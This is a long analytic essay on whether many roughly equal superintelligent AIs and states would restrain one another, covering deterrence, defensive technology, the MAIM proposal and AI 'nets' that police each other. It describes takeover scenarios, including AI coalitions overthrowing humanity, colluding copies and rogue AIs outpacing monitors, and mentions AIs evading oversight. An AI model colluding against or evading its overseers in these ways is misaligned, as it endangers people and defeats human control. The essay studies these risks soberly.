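Different developers' AIs might also join forces. Kokotajlo came to think the likely danger was a group of powerful AI systems forming "a new coalition in which AIs call the shots". He also imagined AIs gaining control of the company that built them, which then gains control of a government through lobbying and activism. Neither scenario requires one AI to outgrow all the others.

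We therefore can't infer the number of Powers from Epoch's estimate that two billion AI agents could soon exist. If each leading developer controlled its own models, there might be about half a dozen Powers in two countries, nearly all dependent on one chip manufacturer. Bostrom expected governments that saw an intelligence explosion coming to monitor the leading projects or take them over. If the American and Chinese governments each took over the projects in their own country, there would be two Powers.

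## Could humans survive the weapons that new technology makes possible?

Brown's argument depends on humanity surviving until there are Powers to balance one another. Before then, people would have powerful new weapons and only ordinary human judgment to control them. In March 1999 Brown thought humans could cope with the technology, but gave no reason. Yudkowsky thought the technology would probably kill everyone.

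### Yudkowsky's forecast of a nanotechnology war

In a message of March 25, 1999, den Otter quotes the dates Yudkowsky attached to his estimate that humanity had at most a 30 percent chance. Yudkowsky's most realistic date for a seed AI was 2020, at least five years too late to prevent the nanotechnology war he expected before 2015. At best, his own AI project would succeed in 2006, but the war could start as early as 2003.

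Yudkowsky was more afraid of weapons built with nanotechnology than of "gray goo", the accident many people worried about, in which self-copying machines escape and consume everything. In January 1999 Yudkowsky told Brown that such weapons would be more destructive than nuclear ones, easier to develop unnoticed, better suited to a first strike and more rewarding to use. Nuclear powers that felt threatened might attack before a rival had them.

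In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, Yudkowsky (August 1999) gave a timetable starting from the first working nanotechnology. Military weapons would take three months, spaceships six months, defenses against accidents a year, a lunar colony two years and uploading four years. He thought defenses against the military weapons would never come.

The only analysis he considered "halfway sane" was Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, published by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler helped found to prepare for nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that automated weapons production would make a confrontation between rough equals unstable, because each side would feel pressure to start a full-scale buildup first, and that the danger would be greatest while the technology was emerging. In Brown's gradual future, the technology would emerge over a long period among rough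 equals, so Gubrud's argument applies directly.

Brown did not think even a nuclear war would end civilization. He thought such a war would kill a huge number of people and set industry back to its level before the Second World War for a couple of decades, but the survivors would still reach the Singularity. Yudkowsky doubted that the survivors would do any better the second time.

In July, Yudkowsky and Brown discussed what could destroy a whole civilization. Yudkowsky argued that every advance had helped attackers more than defenders and made global destruction easier. If the trend continued, he said, one person with a basement lab could eventually blow up the planet. Brown thought the trend was temporary. He argued that nuclear weapons are so dangerous because everyone lives on one small planet, and biological weapons because we can't improve our immune systems. He expected space settlement,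 sealed habitats and genetic engineering to reverse the trend within a century, and thought mature nanotechnology would favor defenders. But he admitted that the hard part was surviving the transition, when the weapons exist but there is no room for the countermeasures. The March argument had treated this transition as manageable.

### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, based a strategy on the forecast. He estimated that, at the current pace, nanotechnology would arrive in 2010, AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. He thought uploading was too far off to arrive before nanotechnology, but that money and programmers could speed up AI by ten years or more. He therefore wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

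Yudkowsky thought the work was too large for one team, so he wanted to start an industry. Volunteers would write the core of an open-source AI, which companies would first use as a tool for writing and debugging software. The companies would contribute their improvements to the AI until a final project could run the seed AI on rented supercomputers. A nonprofit would coordinate all this, and about $100,000 would be enough to start. After he and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, Yudkowsky dropped the plans for an industry and open-source development because he now thought a small private team could do the job. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the case for founding the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

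Yudkowsky set out his fallback plans in a section called "If nanotech comes first". Some people would have to survive in space stations that could support them indefinitely, and engineers would design the stations in advance to save time. Programmers would also design a "brute-force" seed AI, too inefficient for existing computers, and run it as soon as nanotechnology produced faster ones. He considered this the most effective precaution. If it failed, surgeons might try to boost a human brain with tiny machines. Yudkowsky also thought the mere prospect of nanotechnology might set off a nuclear war, so he wanted to store knowledge about AI somewhere likely to survive, such as Australia.

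Brown's earlier objection to den Otter, who wanted to escape to Mars, also applied to the space stations. In *Space Colony Survival*, Brown (1999) calculated that a colony would need at least several hundred thousand people, and more likely millions, to maintain its own equipment and continue scientific research, while a massive worldwide effort could send only a few hundred. A colony would become feasible only with nanotechnology or AI, and on Yudkowsky's timetable the weapons would arrive 21 months before a lunar colony. Designing the stations in advance would narrow the gap, but an army could also design its weapons in advance.

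*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* reprints a 2002 passage in which Bostrom gave a more general argument for the same order. A superintelligence could shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanotechnology and adequate defenses against it, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. This is a good argument if the superintelligence is friendly, but if haste makes a friendly one less likely, preparation matters more than which technology comes first.

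The race could also start the war it was meant to prevent. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter on how to live with many AIs, points out that several countries have nuclear weapons and that each would have reason to attack a rival that was about to take over the world with an AI. They might attack even if such an AI were impossible, as long as they believed it was possible. Yudkowsky had made the same argument about nanotechnology.

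### What the failed forecasts show

No nanotechnology war has happened, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. In the Plan, Yudkowsky gave a 95 percent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, and he was wrong by a wide margin. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017) still estimated that the most advanced kind was decades away. No seed AI took off in 2020 either, though AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. AI has therefore pulled ahead of nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky had hoped, without anyone carrying out his plan. He has since disowned everything he wrote before 2002.

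These failures show that the deadline was wrong, and so was the reason for hurrying. If the institute had built a seed AI by 2010, it would have accepted what Yudkowsky then considered roughly even odds of everyone dying, in order to avoid a war that did not happen.

But they provide little evidence about whether Brown was right. He claimed that people could cope with ultratechnology, but the technology he had in mind never arrived, so nobody has had to cope with it. Dangerous technologies that did arrive provide better evidence. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 and only nine countries have them. But that is largely because the material for a bomb is hard to make, so it is weak evidence about weapons that are easy to make.

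### Small risks from many people

In October 1999 Yudkowsky argued that nobody could suppress nanotechnology or AI indefinitely, because both would keep getting easier "until eventually one person can do it". This part of his argument also applies to other destructive technologies, whenever they arrive. As such a technology gets cheaper, more people can use it, and the total risk grows even if almost none of them would.

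Suppose 1,000 people or groups are able to cause a global catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in any given year. The risk of a catastrophe in a given year is then about 1 percent (1 − 0.99999^1,000). Over 50 years, the risk is about 39 percent (1 − 0.99999^50,000), even though any one of the 1,000 would almost certainly not cause one in that time.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

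| Change to the example | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Each actor is half as likely to do it | 22% |
| Ten times as many actors | 99% |
| The number of actors doubles every ten years | 95% |
| Defenses stop nine attempts in ten | 5% |
| Actors double every ten years, and defenses stop nine in ten | 27% |
| Good defenses end the danger after ten years | 10% |

Brown's position in July corresponds to the last row. If the dangerous period is short, humanity can survive a yearly risk that would be ruinous over a century. The second-to-last row is more worrying, because even with very good defenses, the risk rises if those defenses stay the same while the number of possible attackers grows.

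The calculation also treats the risk per actor as known. Suppose instead there is an even chance that no such weapon is possible and an even chance that each actor's yearly risk is 2 in 100,000. The average yearly risk per actor is the same as before, but the total risk over 50 years falls to 32 percent, the average of zero in the first case and 63 percent in the second. Finding out early which case we are in would be valuable.

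Some people do want to cause mass destruction, but so far it has been hard to achieve. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and the wish to kill on a huge scale, yet its biological attacks failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about a dozen people. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, worries that superintelligent AI would remove this difficulty. He points out that even an AI under perfect control would be extremely dangerous if it obeyed a group like Aum Shinrikyo. So even if a gradual arrival of many obedient AIs prevented any of them from taking over, it could still greatly increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe.

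### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom credits luck for our not having drawn one, since we can't uninvent a technology. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He argues that some people would have evaded a ban on physics research, nobody could have confiscated all the glass, and many cities would have been destroyed.

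He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no world authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have the usual wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to confidently reject it.

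A black ball could be an easy weapon, but it could also be a weapon that gives governments a strong reason to strike first, or a profitable activity that does a little harm each time and ruins the world when billions of people do it, like a much worse form of global warming. More Powers, or more people with access to strong AI, would probably make these three dangers worse, since there would be more parties to restrain. A black ball could also be an experiment with a hidden danger.

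Changing people's minds works least well against easy weapons. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. In the table above, halving the danger from each actor cut the risk almost in half, but Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would cut it by only 5 or 10 percent. His figure is smaller because he doesn't know how destructive each attack would be. If one attacker might kill anywhere from a million people to everyone, the number of attackers needed to ruin civilization could be anywhere from one to many thousands, so halving the number of attackers would seldom determine whether civilization survives.

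He concludes that only extremely effective policing and strong global governance would protect the world against black balls in general. He imagines, for example, everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI watches for suspicious behavior and alerts human officers. The system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output.

Critics have mostly objected to this remedy. When Hanson discussed the paper in 2018, he thought it was fine to look for overlooked benefits of stronger government as long as people looked equally hard for overlooked dangers. Bostrom says he leaves the downsides almost entirely aside. They matter for survival as well as for freedom. A tyrant who is impossible to remove could take control of a surveillance state, and the state could drive some of its subjects to the kind of violence it was meant to prevent. In the many-actors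 example, a surveillance state would reduce successful attacks but add one very powerful actor.

Nielsen takes the danger seriously but doubts that the urn fully describes it. He uses the term "recipe for ruin" for simple instructions that an ordinary small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. Whether instructions are a recipe for ruin often depends on what else exists. A germ that would devastate one population may not harm an immune one, and a missile is less dangerous if a working shield was invented first. Nielsen allows that some recipes might defeat every defense, in which case the only protection would be never to discover them. How dangerous the others are depends on the order in which things are invented.

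### Building the defenses first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a strategy he called differential technological development. Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made this the basis of a political program in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though he said the "d" could also mean decentralized, democratic or differential. Buterin wanted faster progress on technologies that help people protect themselves without a central protector, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and secure computers. He argued that societies stay freer and more peaceful where defense is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland.

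Buterin also saw that the defenses might not be ready in time. In a follow-up in January 2025, he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if AI became too dangerous too quickly. This would be a lot of central control for a decentralized program, even with several international bodies sharing that control.

Peterson and colleagues at the Foresight Institute have worked out a decentralized defense in more detail. They want a network of automated monitors that watch for weapons and check one another for misbehavior. The monitors would keep what they saw secret from humans unless it met criteria everyone had agreed on beforehand. Engineers can simulate advanced nanotechnology before anyone can build it, so they could design the network openly in advance, and all countries could switch it on at the same moment.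 The network would also need computers that attackers can't break into. Peterson and colleagues note that researchers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but that the industry has trillions of dollars tied up in insecure systems.

In 1999 Yudkowsky dismissed defenses of this kind as "a pipe dream". The Foresight proposal also has a subtler problem. As described, the finished network would have an effective monopoly of force, so it would be a singleton by Bostrom's broad definition, even though nobody would own it and many parties would run it. That may be the best kind of singleton, but it is very different from Brown's society of equals with nothing above them.

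Peterson and her coauthors also doubt that people act in time once a danger is obvious. They had seen weak responses to cyberattacks that exposed serious flaws, and they predicted that panic after a major breach would lead people to put even more effort into established methods that cannot work. Brown's confidence that humans could cope depends on people responding better than this.

Another approach, societal resilience, is to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage. Kapoor and his coauthors, who make the case for it, don't expect anyone to keep capable AI away from attackers for long. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most protection has to be placed where the harm would occur. An email filter can block a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it, and a hospital with working backups can recover from a ransomware attack. They also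 warn that restricting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure and leave fewer people able to build defenses. Resilience works against many threats, including ones nobody predicted. It works less well when a single attack is enough to end civilization, because there would be no recovery.

### Attackers and defenders in 2025 and 2026

AI has helped both attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had stopped a spying campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's model Claude against about thirty organizations, and the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though only a few of the attacks succeeded. The US defense research agency DARPA held a contest for programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, the programs found 86 percent of the flaws that the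 organizers had planted and repaired 68 percent, at an average cost of about $150 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted.

AI's ability to exploit software flaws rose sharply in early 2026. In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, but had turned flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. AI then seemed better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which would favor defenders. A month later a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 181 times in the same test. Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave it first to organizations that maintain widely used software, so they could repair their flaws before attackers had anything similar.

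A head start like this is differential development in practice, and it works only as long as others can't get the leading model. Open-weight models trail the leading ones by about four months. Large software companies can fix a lot in that time, but many hospitals, factories and small firms can't. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted in 2025 that AI would widen the gap between organizations that keep up with the threat and those that don't.

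The evidence in biology is more limited and harder to interpret. In a 2025 test of practical virology knowledge, OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialties. But an attacker needs more than knowledge. In a randomized trial that summer, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks, with help either from AI or from the internet alone. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. Today's models are far more capable than the ones in the trial, so the result is better evidence of how much skill laboratory work takes than of how much AI can help now.

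Defenders in biology have used AI too. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI-designed proteins could get past the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous material. Before publishing, they told the manufacturers and helped them improve the software, which then caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to be harmful. The fix works only at companies that screen their orders.

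Human bodies are much harder to update than software. A company can send a software fix to a billion devices within days, but the first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval. That was a record, and most of the world waited much longer. An attacker who got ahead of biological defenses could therefore stay ahead for a long time. Governments could build clean air systems, stocks of good masks and early detection now, because these don't depend on knowing which disease is coming.

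## Would equally matched Powers restrain one another?

Even if growth stays gradual and nobody gets far enough ahead to beat all the others combined, Brown's argument works only if the Powers leave one another alone, or at least stop any Power that doesn't. He never said why they would. Den Otter gave a reason a year later, when he and Yudkowsky argued about whether a group of uploads could live safely without a Sysop, the protective AI that Yudkowsky wanted to put in charge.

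### Den Otter's case for deterrence

Yudkowsky said that den Otter's thousand uploads would need a peace treaty and some process to guarantee it. Den Otter's answer was mutually assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War form of mutual deterrence. He granted that this was "not a very stable system, perhaps", but thought an evolving superintelligence was no more stable.

He was optimistic because a fight to the death among a thousand equals would give each of them terrible odds, and he didn't believe that superintelligent beings would prefer those odds to a compromise. Den Otter also proposed an "Assembly of Independent Powers", though he joked that its members might begin by trying to assassinate each other.

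Yudkowsky had already told another list member that deterrence would not work for nanotechnology "and it sure won't work for Minds". Twelve days later, he accepted that a standoff among Powers was physically plausible if defense beats attack, or if the victim can detect any unstoppable attack in time to launch an unstoppable retaliation. These cases were the basis for his 20 to 40 percent chance that a standoff would be stable, though he offered no calculation and said he wouldn't really argue with 10 to 70 percent. He still doubted that the Powers could reach that state together.

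Rationality alone does not settle whether equally matched Powers would hold back. Suppose two Powers each own half the Solar System, and each values owning all of it only 10 percent more. If neither fears an attack, striking first makes sense only with a better than 91 percent chance of winning (1/1.1). But if each believes there is a 50 percent chance that the other will eventually strike and win, waiting is worth half as much, and a chance of winning of about 45 percent is enough to justify an attack. Fear makes each Power more likely to attack, which gives the other more reason to be afraid.

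Den Otter's own picture of a superintelligence makes restraint less likely. He argued that any mind that wants to survive will see other minds as gaps in its control, and will rank them by how much they threaten or benefit it. A Power that thinks this way would not only gain territory by removing a rival but also close a gap in its control.

### What stable deterrence requires

The threat of retaliation deters an attack only if the victim could still strike back hard enough after being hit first. The victim also has to notice the attack and identify the attacker. And relative strength has to change slowly, or somebody will do better by attacking now than by waiting.

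Nuclear powers protect their ability to retaliate mostly by hiding weapons in submarines. Suppose a Power hides ten weapons, any one of which would be enough to deter an attack, and a rival has a 50 percent chance of finding each. The rival's chance of finding all ten is about 0.1 percent. If better sensors raise the chance of finding each weapon to 90 percent, the chance of finding them all is 35 percent, and at 99 percent it is 90 percent. So one advance in sensors can turn a safe deterrent into a nearly useless one, perhaps without its owner noticing. Unlike a country, a Power can also keep copies of itself far out in space. But the copies share the same flaws, and an attacker who finds one flaw may be able to disable them all.

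Thinking faster would give Powers more time to assess some attacks, but not all. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which a mind running a thousand times faster than ours would experience as three weeks, plenty of time to check the evidence. An attack on software, however, may show no sign until it succeeds. Powers that had only moments to respond might have to commit to automatic retaliation, and then a false alarm could start a war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

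An attacker is easy to identify when there are two Powers and harder to identify when there are a thousand, because it can hide among the others or frame one of them. The number of pairs that might come into conflict also grows, from 15 with six Powers to 499,500 with a thousand. More Powers means more witnesses, but they help only if they are willing to share what they see.

Fast progress undermines the last requirement most. Hydrogen bombs have been the most powerful weapons since the 1950s, and nobody has built a reliable defense against a large missile attack, so the basic facts of nuclear deterrence have hardly changed in about seventy years. But if growth is fast, a lead of a few months can become overwhelming. A Power that saw a rival approaching such a lead would have reason to attack first, even if it wanted only safety. The rival could promise not to exploit its advantage but would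 have trouble proving it would keep its word.

In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Buterin described a sudden leap as the worst case. For example, someone who found a way to multiply computing power by a hundred could use it to find the other possible improvements before anyone else.

### OpenAI's argument for many AIs

Elon Musk and Sam Altman made much the same bet as den Otter when they helped found OpenAI in December 2015. They planned to share the company's work with everyone, and the journalist Steven Levy asked whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that humanity restrains its bad members because most people are good and act together. He expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He feared a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it if it went wrong.

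The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the interview in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) and thought it focused on the wrong danger. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage in any fair race because skipping the tests is quicker. If Dr. Good also publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the AI and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

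Alexander compared the plan to an imaginary campaign against nuclear monopoly. In his story, the elites of 1920 worry that one country will control the atomic bomb, so they invent one that anybody can build from car parts. They mail the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but many people make mistakes when building the bomb, and even a small mistake destroys a hemisphere.

He accepted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because there would then be many AIs of roughly equal ability, and people could adjust them until they cooperated. This is close to the future Brown expected, but it also requires that people can control the AIs. If they can't, giving everyone an AI mostly increases the number of people who could lose control of one.

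*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* answers that Dr. Amoral could not work in secret. An AI gains knowledge partly by interacting with the world, which takes time, and early human-level systems would use so many resources that governments could find and stop them. This answer is reasonable while advanced AI needs huge data centers, but it weakens as the same ability takes less computing power to run.

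Alexander has since become less worried about openness. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* he explains that in 2015 people pictured AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone who had them compete with the leading laboratories. Training turned out to need enormous computing power, so people who download a model can use it but can't easily build a better one. He puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones, somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate. If the closed models were aligned, meaning they reliably shared our goals, they would have six months to warn us and prepare. He also says that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so the closed models might not warn anyone.

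Altman's comparison with ordinary crime has another weakness. Good people can contain bad ones because a single criminal can do only limited harm before somebody stops them. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* generally favors openness but expects attack to outpace defense in the long term, partly because human bodies are a fixed and very vulnerable target. A majority of well-behaved AIs could punish an attacker afterward, but that would not help if humanity did not survive the first attack.

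### A net of AIs as police

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* describes how a good majority of AIs might restrain the rest. The AIs would form a "net", watching one another and acting together against any that tried to grow without limit. The paper compares this to the immune system, which stops any one of the body's 30 trillion cells from multiplying unchecked. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since cancer causes about one in six deaths worldwide.

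The net relies on being more intelligent as a whole than any member that breaks away. Suppose the net starts out a hundred times as capable as the rogue and doubles its capability every nine months, while the rogue doubles its own every month. The rogue then catches up in about seven and a half months. The net is safe if it notices and responds within weeks, but not if the rogue stays hidden for most of a year.

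Turchin and Denkenberger think openness would help. If AI teams shared their data and results, none could gain a secret advantage, and a team that stopped sharing would attract attention. Members would also learn faster than outsiders, which would give everyone a reason to join. But a team could join, take what the others published and keep its own best discoveries secret, and the more the others shared, the more it would gain by doing this.

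They list several conditions for a lasting arrangement. The AIs must benefit from cooperation and have a peaceful way to resolve disputes. They should want different things, so that a mistake in one AI's goals does not decide everything. The size of space also helps, because AIs with huge ambitions can expand in different directions. These conditions describe an already peaceful society better than they explain how rivals would create one. The two authors themselves ask whether the net would collapse into war or dictatorship.

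One attack could also kill everyone before other AIs could stop it. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of a very large nuclear bomb designed to spread radioactive cobalt. They answer that enough AIs could probably watch one another closely enough to prevent local preparations for such an attack. This would go well beyond deterrence, because it would require access to every laboratory and computer where somebody might make those preparations. AI systems have also sometimes evaded human oversight, so people couldn't simply rely on them to report honestly on one another.

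Turchin and Denkenberger call the finished net a "Multipolar Singleton". It contains many Powers, but together they can enforce decisions on any member.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

States would probably act to protect themselves rather than wait for a group of AIs to do it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) propose a form of deterrence for the period before superintelligence exists, called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and go as far as bombing data centers. The idea is that each country expects this response, so none makes the bid.

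Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival from getting the weapon at all, rather than to punish an attack afterward, as in nuclear deterrence. This directly addresses the problem of fast change, because it keeps a lead from becoming decisive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this situation, because data centers are vulnerable and no government would stand by while a rival built something that could subdue it. To make the standoff safer, they recommend agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centers away from cities and allowing inspections.

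Critics doubt that governments could tell when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold warns that an intelligence service might miss a software advance that needs few extra chips, or might mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance and attack. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI research moves from one model to the next with no obvious point at which a rival has gone too far.

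In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also question the comparison with nuclear weapons. A country can be confident that its missiles will destroy a city, but much less confident that an attack will stop an AI program, because developers can keep copies of their models elsewhere and rebuild. An attack that only delays the program leaves the attacker facing an angry rival with the same ambition.

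MAIM could still gain time, because even a moderate risk of sabotage may persuade a government to accept inspections or slow down. But it works best while AI depends on a few large data centers that humans own. Once a Power can run on many scattered machines and defend them itself, bombing a data center no longer threatens it much.

### Buterin's answer to *AI 2027*

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin disputes an assumption critics of deterrence often make, that a superintelligence could kill everyone without much risk to itself. In the scenario's bad ending, the leading American and Chinese AIs create a joint successor called Consensus-1, which wipes out humanity in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI nearly godlike abilities while everyone else's defenses stay about where they were, even though medicine in the same story has cured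 cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories, the second strongest can install air filters.

Buterin works through an example with airborne disease. Cleaner indoor air might reduce transmission fourfold, immediately telling people that they are infected might reduce it threefold, and a simple boost to the immune system might reduce it by a factor of 1.5. If the effects multiply and nearly everybody has the protection, together they would reduce transmission by a factor of 18. Somebody with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so this would be roughly enough to stop measles from spreading. Buterin admits that a biological war against an AI would still be extremely dangerous.

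His argument doesn't depend on a perfect defense, because an attack may not be worth attempting if it is likely to fail even partly. An AI that already has a powerful position could lose it if the survivors fought back. This kind of deterrence by defense requires no threat to destroy anyone, and it avoids some of the trouble with attribution, since a filter works no matter who released the germ.

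*My response to AI 2027* names three conditions for these defenses to matter. Local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. That AI must also be unable to hack every country's defenses at once. Finally, it must not control information so completely that people see no need to defend themselves. Buterin is optimistic about defending against hacking because he expects developers with good AI to find nearly all the serious flaws in critical software before releasing it. Against manipulation, he wants everyone to have a loyal personal AI, so that anyone facing a superhuman persuader has a nearly superhuman adviser.

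Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in the scenario nobody ever learns to make an AI loyal to anyone. He agreed that a friendly rival AI could build defenses against any particular weapon, but he expected power to be too concentrated by then and thought a rival six months behind would probably lose. He would feel more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one had an AI it could trust. Tom Davidson, who had modeled takeoff speeds, thought a six-month lead mattered less than Kokotajlo suggested, because large physical projects take years even with AI. Davidson's point seems right for factories and weapons, but slow construction would give little protection against an attack on software.

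In the same discussion, Yudkowsky questioned people who expected defensive AI to keep up. He asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of "AI-induced psychosis", the delusions some users develop in long conversations with chatbots. Nobody had built it before the problem appeared. Buterin shows that defenders would have the means to protect themselves in a world of rapid progress, but Yudkowsky's example is a reason to doubt that they would use those means in time.

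### Would AIs built alike take the same side?

Buterin's defenders need at least one strong AI that will work against the attacker. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in the comments on Kokotajlo's post that the scenario contains no such AI. All the best systems belong to one coalition, and people would have to ask that coalition to build their defenses. It could refuse to build the ones that would stop it, or build them badly. Davidson suggested asking human experts to list promising defenses and checking whether the AI had left any out. Kokotajlo doubted that this would convince enough people, because experts always disagree about priorities and an AI could run many impressive safety projects while neglecting the few that mattered.

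Demski doubted that hundreds of AI companies would be much safer than a handful, because they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data. Rival companies' models could then share an unintended goal, just as copies of one model could. Having the models vote on each action, as den Otter wanted his several Sysops to do, might not help. Yudkowsky pointed out that we trust committees because different people are blind to different things, which may not be true of minds with a common design.

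AIs that think alike may also find it easier to make agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argued that two players who know they reason identically should cooperate, because each can conclude that the other will make the same choice, so either both cooperate or both betray. He called this superrationality.

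In 2000, Yudkowsky considered it "nonthinkable" that such reasoning could hold a treaty among Powers together. He may well have been right about uploads of different people, because none of them would know how the others reason. Hofstadter's argument fits copies of one AI better. They might keep a truce without the threat of retaliation, but they could just as easily unite against everyone who thinks differently.

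AIs that think alike can still want different things. Two copies of one model can work for opposing armies, and if each really wants its own side to win, their similarity only makes them well matched. A coalition of AIs with different goals could also break up over how to divide what it wins. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, expected several misaligned superintelligences to cooperate in overthrowing humanity. GideonF replied that one of three such AIs might prefer to side with the humans if they offered it, say, 80 percent of all future resources instead of the third it would get from its partners. Thane Ruthenis objected that humans couldn't enforce the deal or check that it was genuine, and that the AI could betray them as soon as it had won.

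There is no good evidence yet about whether real superintelligences would be rivals, so rivalry among their owners is a weak reason to expect rivalry among the AIs.

### How a balance can end in agreement

Even Powers that distrust each other have a reason to bargain, because war is wasteful. Suppose one Power has a 60 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything. By fighting, the stronger Power can expect 48 percent of the present total (60 percent of the remaining 80), and the weaker can expect 32 percent. Any division that gives the stronger Power between 48 and 68 percent is better for both than war.

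The difficulty is making the bargain last. If the stronger Power's chance of winning rises to 90 percent next year, it will want to renegotiate. Human states have no complete solution to this, but Powers might. They could give up their separate weapons and build a joint successor whose goals combine theirs in the agreed proportions, as the two AIs do in *AI 2027*. But each would need to be sure the other had not hidden a trick in the design. Yudkowsky told one would-be peacemaker that he couldn't see his source code and "almost certainly wouldn't trust it" if he could. Powers might be much better than people at checking such code, but they would also be better at hiding things in it.

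List members had anticipated this outcome. In December 1998, Bostrom (1998) quoted Yudkowsky's remark that if everyone could enhance their intelligence at exactly the same pace, they would probably "coalesce into a singleton" like the one a lone AI would create. Bostrom answered that this could easily happen even if their pace differed. When Yudkowsky argued that a thousand uploads would have to create a Sysop to keep the peace, den Otter partly agreed, replying "In a way yes, for the time being anyway", and asked how intelligent the Sysop should be.

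In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory, such as taxes and who owns what. Two Powers that merely refrain from attacking each other would not form a singleton, but they would if they created a body able to overrule them both.

Such a body can form gradually, without anyone founding it. Bostrom describes a moral code that tells its followers to favor others who follow it. At first, joining brings only a small advantage. As more agents join, outsiders lose more trade and protection, until nearly everyone has an interest in joining. If members can detect and punish cheating, and the code is detailed enough to coordinate the whole society, the result is a singleton with no ruler.

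Such an arrangement could solve problems that independent Powers may be unable to solve. It could end arms races, which use up resources even if nobody fights. It could also stop a race to colonize space in which everyone wastes resources just to arrive first, an outcome Hanson's modeling predicts if nobody is in charge. It would appeal to Powers worried about deterrence mainly because they could slow down together, and none would have to adopt a dangerous new technology merely because another might.

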